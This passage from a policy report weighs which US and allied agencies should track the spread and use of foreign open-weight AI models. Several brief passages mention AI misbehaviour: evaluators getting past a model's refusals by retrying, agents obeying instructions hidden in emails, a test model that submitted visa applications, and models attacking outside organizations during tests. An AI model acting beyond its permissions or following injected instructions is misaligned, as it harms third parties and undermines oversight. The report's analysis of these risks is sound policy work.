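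The Senate Intelligence Committee approved that bill by 14 votes to 3 in May, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The provision most relevant to monitoring abroad would require the director of national intelligence to analyze the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before Commerce granted the license, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains. The analysis would cover the buyer country's own export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and the chance that it would pass the technology on, according to IANS's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill*.

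This would give analysts a regular reason to study how AI spreads through countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. But published weights don't need a license, so a country could use Qwen throughout its ministries without prompting an assessment.

The same bill would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. None of its 11 sections on AI would create a similar one for foreign models, though the Taiwan task force would be a reasonable pattern to copy. Analysts could agree in advance on signs of an approaching release, such as a large chip purchase or a lab's sudden demand for electricity, and then watch for them. NTIA proposed a similar approach with its indicators and thresholds.

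The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. That bill would create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies, who would advise the director, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the bill would also write NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand it.

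### Strategic surprise

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model startled officials in Washington, the House Select Committee on China urged the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" in AI. The committee worried that an adversary could gain a decisive advantage before a conflict began, and called the agencies' efforts piecemeal. It wanted them to identify the companies, researchers, data centers, energy projects and smuggling networks that mattered most to China's progress. It also recommended war games and contingency plans.

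Much of that list is ordinary intelligence work. But the committee wanted the national security agencies to do their monitoring "through the Commerce Department and other appropriate departments", so the recommendation doesn't clearly favor an intelligence lead. It also concerned China's progress toward very advanced systems, so a monitor that followed it exactly would learn a lot about the reproduction of capabilities but little about their adoption in third countries.

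Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also used DeepSeek to argue for watching foreign projects. He welcomed the intelligence task in the 2025 plan because more warning would give leaders time to prepare a response. But he noted that many policymakers seemed surprised by DeepSeek even though some public sources had pointed out the company's importance months earlier. The agencies may still have noticed it and sent warnings that nobody acted on.

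Chris Meserole described a similar failure to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a group funded by six large AI companies. He testified that the latest models' ability to find and exploit software flaws was in line with forecasts more than a year old and "should not have come as a surprise" (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). He proposed better information sharing between companies and the government.

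In both cases, the information was public but didn't reach the right officials, or didn't persuade them. The intelligence agencies' access to senior officials is therefore an important argument for giving them the job, perhaps as important as their secret sources. Their analysts brief the president and the cabinet regularly, while a CAISI report may stay within the Commerce Department for months.

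### Classified tests of cyber ability

Trump gave NSA a central role in testing models three days before he signed NSPM-11. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave Treasury, the Defense Department (now also called the War Department) and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Defense was to act through NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

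The three departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building exceeds that threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting the White House, CISA and others. If the model is covered, the developer can use the order's voluntary 30-day access scheme and work with officials to choose which trusted partners also get early access.

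Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and lets NSA build tests from software flaws it doesn't want to reveal. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold makes sense. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little.

The order doesn't mention foreign or open-weight models, but once NSA had a working test, NSA could run that test on any Chinese model it could download. By comparing the results with those of American models that weren't public yet, it could measure the lag between closed and open models earlier than CAISI usually can. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the June hearing, said the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do. A president who agreed could extend the order to foreign releases by adding one sentence.

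CAISI has a minor role in this arrangement. The departments must consult Commerce, through NIST, but Commerce has no vote on the threshold. Yet a month and a half after the order, CAISI was publishing its own tests of the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Without a clear division of work, two parts of the government could test the same Chinese models for the same abilities without sharing their results.

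### The September advisory

The clearest public example of intelligence work on the spread of AI is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which NSA, CISA and the FBI released on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models through distillation, saying they had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

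The agencies described how the companies evaded the American labs' ban on customers in China. The companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide information about the user, and a gray market of proxy services known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American lab blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

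Ten billion tokens would be only a ten-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the OpenRouter study. That traffic would be easy to miss if it were spread over many accounts and several labs. A single lab might see a few unusually busy customers, so someone would have to combine records from several labs to recognize a campaign.

According to the advisory, distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and greatly reduced their development time and costs. If that is right, export records are a weaker guide to foreign capabilities than they seem, because a lab with few advanced chips could still catch up by copying. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of its final training run, so the dispute is partly about how people interpreted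 it.

Some details are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or been careless with the dates. They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for a total of less than three weeks before K3's launch, so any such data probably went into a late stage of training.

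It is unclear how much secret collection added. Seventeen months earlier, after meeting American companies and getting a written account from OpenAI, the House Select Committee on China had concluded that DeepSeek very probably used distillation. The companies' own logs could have supplied much of the rest. They are least likely to have supplied the finding that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In the intelligence agencies' analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the word has that meaning here, the finding leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government didn't know.

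The advisory recommends that American AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit, and share what they find with other labs, cloud providers and resellers. It also recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. If a lab flagged a start-up by mistake, the start-up would get worse answers without knowing why.

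### Adoption is mostly visible in public

A more basic objection to an intelligence lead is that ordinary commercial adoption abroad, the least-watched part of the problem, isn't secret. A survey can establish that a Philippine hospital uses GLM-5.2 if the hospital is willing to answer, so there is no need to intercept its communications. CNAS seems to take a similar view. None of the six recommendations in its report is addressed to ODNI, the CIA or NSA. CNAS recommends that Commerce publish a report on China's AI industry twice a year and assess the risks of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release.

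Critics have long accused the intelligence agencies of valuing stolen secrets over better information that is publicly available. If an analyst spent a year building a good count of model use in Indonesia, colleagues might regard it as market research rather than intelligence. Much of the agencies' analysis also takes place on classified networks that are cut off from the internet, which makes it harder to follow model releases on sites like Hugging Face.

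Supporters can reply that open-source intelligence, the systematic use of public information, is already part of the agencies' work, and that the House bill would strengthen it. An agency that holds both public and secret information can check one against the other. For example, a sudden jump in a model's downloads in one country would mean more to an analyst who knew that the country's army was building an AI system. This is a good argument for giving intelligence analysts the public data, but they could get it from Commerce without collecting it themselves.

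### Americans in the data

American law limits how intelligence agencies can collect, keep and share information about US persons, a category that includes American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents. This is a serious problem when records cover both US persons and foreigners, as they do at OpenRouter and Hugging Face, which are American companies with customers at home and abroad. Anysphere, also an American company, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it to programmers everywhere. NSA can freely investigate Moonshot's work on the original model, but it has to be much more careful when investigating how Anysphere used it.

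Even when an agency legally learns of an American company's role, its reports normally hide the company's name, and officials who want the name have to ask for it. A warning that "a US company" has built a popular product on a Chinese model wouldn't be much use to a Homeland Security official trying to find out which product. The Senate bill would write procedures for requesting names into law.

The agencies also can't, on their own authority, order a company to hand over its records. The Senate bill would state that the director of national intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, a limit that has applied to the CIA since 1947. The FBI can investigate inside the United States, but it needs grounds, and downloading Qwen isn't a crime.

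These limits matter less for adoption that takes place entirely abroad. A monitor also rarely needs to know who individual users are. For example, OpenRouter could tell the government how many tokens its Indonesian customers sent to each model without identifying anyone. But CAISI or BIS could ask for the same totals, and a company with many foreign customers would probably rather be seen helping either of them than helping NSA.

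### Technical staff

Intelligence agencies compete for AI specialists with companies that pay far more. Their hires also need security clearances, which normally require US citizenship and so rule out many researchers in the field. IAPS researcher Cara Labrador warned in 2025 that the government couldn't wait months in a crisis to hire and clear experts. She proposed a reserve of outside experts who already had clearances, and wanted the national security agencies, including the intelligence agencies, to assess the AI skills they had.

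NSPM-11 includes an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. Trump also told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities. The Senate bill would add a fellowship for intelligence staff to work at technology companies and then return. These measures could help, but a reserve is better suited to emergencies than to following dozens of models week after week.

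The agencies could get some of the expertise from elsewhere in government. The Senate bill would have NSA's AI Security Center offer outside researchers a place to run security experiments, including tests of models before release. The agencies could also rely on CAISI to test Chinese models, but CAISI would then do much of the monitor's technical work without being in charge of it.

### Who gets to read the findings

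The intelligence agencies can publish warnings when they want to, which matters because a hospital choosing a model can't use a warning that only people with clearances may read. They marked the September advisory for unrestricted sharing and named companies and particular models in it. NSPM-11 also directs the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing the intelligence director's findings on foreign AI with allies.

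Companies may get more from another provision of the Senate bill, a three-year pilot in which NSA's AI Security Center would share intelligence with frontier AI developers. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI defend against distillation. The pilot would apparently leave out companies that adopt Chinese models but don't develop frontier ones, such as Airbnb, DoorDash or a bank in Seoul.

NSA also has a conflict of interest that CAISI doesn't. It defends networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw in a popular Chinese model might give it a way into thousands of organizations abroad. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw so that people can fix it or keep it secret for intelligence use. The Senate bill would have the NSA director evaluate whether that process is good enough at identifying flaws in AI. Until companies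 and allies knew how the government made such decisions, they would have reason to wonder whether NSA's silence about a model meant it had found nothing wrong.

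## The case for one coordinating office

BIS would need CAISI's tests to judge a new model. CAISI would need the intelligence agencies' sources, and those agencies would need commercial data that companies would rather give to someone else. No single agency sees all of a model's release, abilities, users and the harm it does. Supporters of a coordinating office conclude that someone should be responsible for combining this information.

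Suppose CAISI finds that agents built on a new Chinese model often obey instructions hidden in emails. An American embassy hears that a Kenyan port operator has bought scheduling software based on the same model. A Texas port operator that uses the same software tells CISA that someone has hijacked its scheduling agent. Each agency might treat its own report as routine. An analyst who saw all three would know to warn the Kenyan port, and probably the software company's other customers.

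Departments also disagree about what to do. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, are said to favor a harsher approach to Chinese open-weight models, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick is reportedly more sympathetic to keeping them available. A department that has taken a side has a reason to choose figures that support it. An office with no policy of its own could at least make them all use the same count. Even the popular figure of 60 percent needs a common definition. Rogin and Frankel use it for Chinese models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026, whereas the congressional report's 60 percent covers only American traffic.

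### What embassies and trade staff hear

Economic officers in American embassies already report on their host countries' technology purchases. They meet ministers, read tenders and hear when a Chinese cloud company offers a ministry cheap computing power. Axios reported that Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce official now at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), said on a panel that China can often supply the infrastructure around a model free or at much lower cost. A ministry that runs Qwen on a Chinese company's servers will probably find it harder to switch than one that downloaded the weights. Embassy officers could find out which of these a ministry has done, which download counts don't show.

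The public orders and plans on AI don't call for embassies to report which models foreign banks and ministries use. NSPM-11 gives the State Department the job of sharing findings with allies but doesn't mention collecting them. Collecting some of this information would take little staff time. If an officer in each of 20 embassies spent two days a quarter asking large local organizations about their models, the total would be 160 working days a year, less than one full-time job. The answers would be rough, and some organizations wouldn't know which models were in the software they had bought.

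State also runs Pax Silica, which aims to build an American-led bloc for AI and chip supply chains. Axios reports that 35 countries signed its "Declaration on AI Opportunity". The department could ask those governments to publish a list of the models their ministries use, but the diplomats asking would also be promoting American AI. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary in charge, has called other countries' push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". A foreign official who had heard that might hesitate to tell an American diplomat how well a Chinese model such as Qwen was working.

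Commerce's trade-promotion staff have the same conflict, since their job is to help American companies find customers abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries. If one of these groups loses a sale in Vietnam to Alibaba, the program's staff will probably hear why. Trump's order directs officials to study barriers to American sales, but not to record what buyers chose instead. Recording that after each lost sale would produce information that neither Hugging Face nor OpenRouter has. It would cover only the buyers that American companies had tried to win, so it would miss small firms that download a free model without contacting a seller.

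### What CISA could learn from breaches

CISA protects federal civilian networks and helps the operators of power grids, ports and other critical infrastructure defend theirs. An order from its parent department, Homeland Security, already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak. The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash want to extend the ban to other Chinese models and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Organizations can't remove a model they don't know they have, so a wider ban would force many of them to inventory the models they use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a group of recommendations on this problem, titled "Know What Is Running".

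Uren reports that DoorDash already checks model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files produce identical codes, so CISA could match codes from different companies without seeing their files. However, any change to the weights produces a different code, so CISA would recognize an exact copy of Kimi K2.5 but not Composer 2.

Outside the United States, CISA depends on what its foreign counterparts tell it. After the autumn attacks on South Korean banks, it could ask the Korean authorities which model powered the hacking tool and whether the banks themselves were running that model. It could also scan the internet for model servers left exposed. A scan would find a carelessly configured server in Manila but miss the well-protected ones, which probably belong to larger organizations.

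CISA's duties mostly concern American systems. A 2022 law required it to write rules making critical infrastructure operators report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the 2025 White House plan calls for Homeland Security to set up a center where American operators can share information about AI threats. CISA has no public assignment to track the AI models used in foreign power grids, even though an attack that works on a foreign grid may also work on an American one running the same software.

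### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, five days after he signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the State Department or Commerce, where BIS, CAISI and the export program are. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members.

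The Force has 120 days to report to the president, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counting from the announcement instead would make the report due on 1 February.

The charter is known mainly through press accounts, none of which mentions open-weight models or the use of AI abroad. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the Force will review AI risks and how the government learns about breaches and hacks, then recommend improvements that agencies can make "under existing authorities". Hindustan Times adds that the Force will look at risks to finance, energy, transportation, farming, water and emergency services, and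 consider whether the law should require AI labs to report security incidents.

Most of the early work concerns American labs. Michael is to develop a system through which labs warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A reporting system for labs can't cover self-hosted models, because the labs don't know about incidents involving them. Z.ai is also unlikely to tell the Pentagon when somebody jailbreaks GLM-5.2.

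The Force could still take up the subject. It has asked the president's outside science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", a phrase broad enough to cover models that can't be withdrawn after release. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, counts open-weight safety and competition with China among five traps that the Force must avoid. He also writes that it plans to assess how adversaries misuse AI. That assessment would cover foreign attackers, but probably not the Indonesian bank that uses Qwen to answer customers.

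The Force has moved quickly, holding its first official meeting 11 days after the announcement and setting up three committees there. It should have good access to the information that agencies already hold, since few officials would ignore a request backed by the vice president. But Bessent's membership means the Force isn't neutral in the dispute over Chinese models.

The Force's obvious weakness is that it may disband once it has reported. CNA reports that the White House described it as established for 120 days. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or was a public-relations exercise.

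Recent history supports Trahan. Executive Order 14110 also created a White House AI Council, which lost its legal basis less than 15 months later when Trump revoked the order. He then told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to a copy of his instructions at CustomsMobile. Some of the people put in charge more recently haven't lasted either. The Force chose Cairncross to help Clayton lead its work on the company accord, but he later lost his job.

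Some bodies without a statute do last, though. The Committee on National Security Systems dates from a presidential directive of 1990, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), and it has outlasted several changes of party in the White House. It writes security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems, which agencies need whoever is president, and NSA gives it staff. A coordinating office for AI would have a better chance of surviving if it produced something other agencies used every month, such as an agreed list of the models that matter and where they are in use.

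### An office created by Congress

In 2023, Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis in their Global Technology Leadership Act. The office would have compared the United States with other countries in important technologies, including AI, using experts and data from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, other departments and private companies. That Congress ended without passing the bill. Of the proposals for a new body, this office fits the monitoring job best, because it would have combined secret and commercial information and would not have licensed or promoted anything. But the senators wanted it to show where America was ahead or behind, which a yearly study can do, while warning a utility about a dangerous model before its release requires staff who monitor developments every week.

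The USCC's 2025 report proposed a different kind of merger. One of its 28 recommendations, listed in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), was to create a "consolidated economic statecraft entity" that would include at least BIS, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, and a State Department office that helps other countries with export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* explains that the commission's reason was China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American controls and sanctions.

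Such an agency could compare a company's chip purchases with its bank transfers and respond with an export control or a sanction. It would be good at catching smugglers, but chip and payment records won't show who has downloaded Qwen, so the merger would help least with open-weight models.

The commission has since published its 2026 report, which covers what it calls the AI tech stack, the chain of technologies from chips to finished products. The report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news item. The commission itself may be the better model for a monitor. Congress created it in October 2000 to "monitor, investigate, and submit to Congress an annual report" on the security effects of trade with China, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). It has done so under five presidents,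 and no president can abolish it by order because it belongs to Congress.

Representative Khanna has proposed a larger body, a federal regulatory agency that would test all AI models for safety, privacy and resistance to cyberattack. Rogin and Frankel quote him as saying that it would be wrong to simply ban Chinese models. His agency would duplicate much of CAISI's testing but would have the legal basis that CAISI lacks. He didn't say that it would have to find out who uses the models abroad.

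New offices start slowly even after Congress has agreed on them. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021. The Senate confirmed the first director in June, and the office didn't receive its $21 million for hiring until November. That 10-month wait was longer than CAISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the best American models. Mergers can take much longer. GAO put the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies, on its list of high-risk government programs in 2003 and kept parts of the department's management on the list for more than 20 years.

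Congress can move faster if it asks for less, such as a committee of existing officials. It required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). The members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. A committee like this costs little and can start within months, but its members already have demanding jobs.

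A law doesn't guarantee that an office will survive, either. In 2019, Congress told ODNI to set up a center on foreign influence operations. In August 2025, ODNI announced that it would fold the center's work into other offices.

### A lead agency that others have to answer

The third design leaves the agencies where they are. Congress or the president would name one as the lead and require the others to send it specified information on a schedule. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, already works this way. Treasury chairs it, and once the committee accepts a case, the law gives the director of national intelligence 30 days to produce a threat analysis, so the director can't ignore the request on the grounds that Treasury is only another department.

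If CAISI were the lead, the duties might be these:

- BIS would send totals each quarter for the chips it had licensed, by country and type of buyer.
- The State Department would send embassies' answers to a standard set of questions about which models local organizations use.
- Trade staff would record which supplier won whenever an American AI package lost.
- CISA would list the models involved in serious breaches, without naming the victims.
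- ODNI would deliver an assessment of each leading foreign model within 30 days of its release.

This design is probably the best of the three for access to data, because it specifies what each agency must hand over. Those requirements would need careful drafting. The Export Control Reform Act protects the confidentiality of license applications, and the 2022 law on cyber incidents limits how the government can use companies' reports. If the law imposed only a vague duty to "share information," each agency's lawyers could decide that these rules take precedence.

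The arrangement could also start quickly, since the staff and most of the records already exist. The president could order it first and Congress could make it permanent later. President Ford likewise created the foreign investment committee by executive order in 1975, and Congress wrote it into law in 2007.

The lead agency would have its own interests. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, so readers might question whether it could report objectively on how badly those exports were doing. CAISI is also tiny compared with some of the agencies that would have to answer it. If NSA missed a deadline, CAISI's director could do little except complain to Congress or the White House, so the deadlines would need to be in the law.

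### Adding a layer without adding information

Critics can object that coordination reorganizes what the government knows without adding to it. If no embassy asks Indonesian banks about their AI models, an office that gathers the embassies' reports will learn nothing about those models. The office will also take up the time of people who could have been collecting that information.

The Justice Department has already added a layer of coordination by creating its own task force on 13 October, nine days after Trump announced the Force. One of the group's six functions is to serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It also takes over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January. A question from Clayton's staff may now pass through two task forces before it reaches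 an FBI analyst. But the group is also meant to stop prosecutors from getting in the way of each other's cases, which could save time.

Sharing information doesn't ensure that anyone will understand it. After the September 2001 attacks, the government set up the National Counterterrorism Center to let analysts see every agency's reports on terrorism in one place. In November 2009, a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that he feared his son had joined extremists in Yemen. Intelligence reports also pointed to a plot based there. The center had access to both, but nobody connected them before the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that, even with the center in place, no agency had considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat.

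That failure is an argument for giving a coordinating office analysts who are each responsible for a particular subject. One might follow the ten most capable open-weight models, and another their use in foreign infrastructure. The office would also need the power to order new collection. If it found that nobody knew which models Indonesian banks used, for example, it could tell the embassy in Jakarta to ask. The Force's reported charter mentions neither such analysts nor this power. The lead-agency design would provide the power if the law let the lead agency add questions to the embassies' standard list.

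Some failures happen even when the information is good. The two House chairmen open their November report with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned publicly in 2012 that the companies' products endangered American networks, but small carriers kept buying them because they were cheap and worked well. The carriers had no affordable alternative, and no one had ordered them to stop. Congress later spent about $5 billion to have the equipment removed.

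## The case for allied institutes and independent researchers

A coordinating office in Washington would still depend on people abroad to find out who uses which models in their countries. When a Chinese lab posts new weights, people in London, Seoul and Nairobi can download them as soon as people in Ohio can. Researchers and officials in those cities know the local software suppliers and can question companies in their own language, and some of the officials can compel answers.

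Foreign governments have reason to be wary of American findings on Chinese models, since the United States competes with China to sell AI to their countries. When the British and American institutes jointly reported in July that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the result as a sign of American leadership. A Malaysian official might discount that claim but accept the same scores from the British institute, because Britain has less to gain from sales of American models.

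Much of the best evidence already comes from outside the US government. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). CrowdStrike can observe attacks in many countries without subpoenas or spying because its customers run its software on their machines.

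### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI, which Britain founded in 2023, says its mission is to give governments, in the plural, "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its research includes monitoring AI development, though in practice it measures what models can do more than who uses them. It publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, so a university in Brazil can run tests with the same software.

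In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly $160 million, about 16 times CAISI's annual funding, though Britain may spend it over several years.

UK AISI tested open-weight models privately through 2025. In July 2026, it published its first analysis of how far they trail closed ones, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. It then matched each open model with a closed one that did about as well, and found that the open models had been released four to seven months later.

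The testers also recorded costs, which help estimate how many attackers could afford to use a model. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. When V4 Pro refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

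UK AISI plans to keep evaluating leading open-weight models and tracking the gap. This comes close to the regular measurement that NTIA wanted, but the published results cover only cyber abilities. UK AISI also studies ways to make open models safer. In a project with the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, researchers removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, which made it harder to teach the finished model the subject later.

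UK AISI's legal position is as weak as CAISI's. It has no statute of its own and isn't a regulator, so it depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British AI safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

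The law would help Britain more with closed models than with open ones. UK AISI needs no legal power to test published weights, and most leading developers are in the United States and China, which the committee describes as outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could threaten OpenAI with the loss of its British customers, but it would have less leverage over a Chinese lab that gives its model away and may have no customers in Britain.

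Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also opened UK AISI's expertise to other countries and will put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human control, so a country that wanted help counting local users of Qwen would probably have to ask for it.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

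The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license can skip the first two if they publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, and don't charge for the model.

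The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the model has an open license, as the news site Arab48 explained in October.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in BIS's 2025 rule. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, so a notice can arrive before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified as posing systemic risk. CAISI and UK AISI rely on developers to volunteer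 such information.

However, efficient training can keep a strong model below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens and that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, so the model that startled Washington would not have required a notice.

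The Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk. It considers test results and the number of users, and it presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. People who download weights don't have to register with the developer, so this count may miss them.

Outside experts can also prompt an investigation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must name the developer and give the panel's reasons. The office then decides whether to demand documents, test the model or take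 no action.

If a member of the panel found that a new Chinese model trained with little computing power could write working attacks on hospital software, the panel could send an alert even though the developer never had to notify anyone. Members of the public can't send alerts, but the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models.

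### Chinese developers and the first requests

These rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Offering a model includes making it available for download, so Z.ai can have legal duties in Europe if it posts weights that Europeans can download, even if it has no office or paying customers there. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

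A developer can avoid the EU's rules by excluding the EU from its license, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market then counts as the model's provider. This might help a monitor learn more, because a German software company is easier to find and question than a lab in Shenzhen.

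The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and post-release monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48, though the Commission didn't name them. The office had evidently worked out which companies offered such models in Europe, and few governments have such a list.

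It isn't clear whether the companies had to answer. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq explains that a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. But The Next Web reports that refusing an information request is punishable. If the rule Mondaq describes also applies to model developers, DeepSeek could ignore the letter until the Commission sent a formal demand.

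By October, the Commission had also publicly asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organizations during tests. It had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

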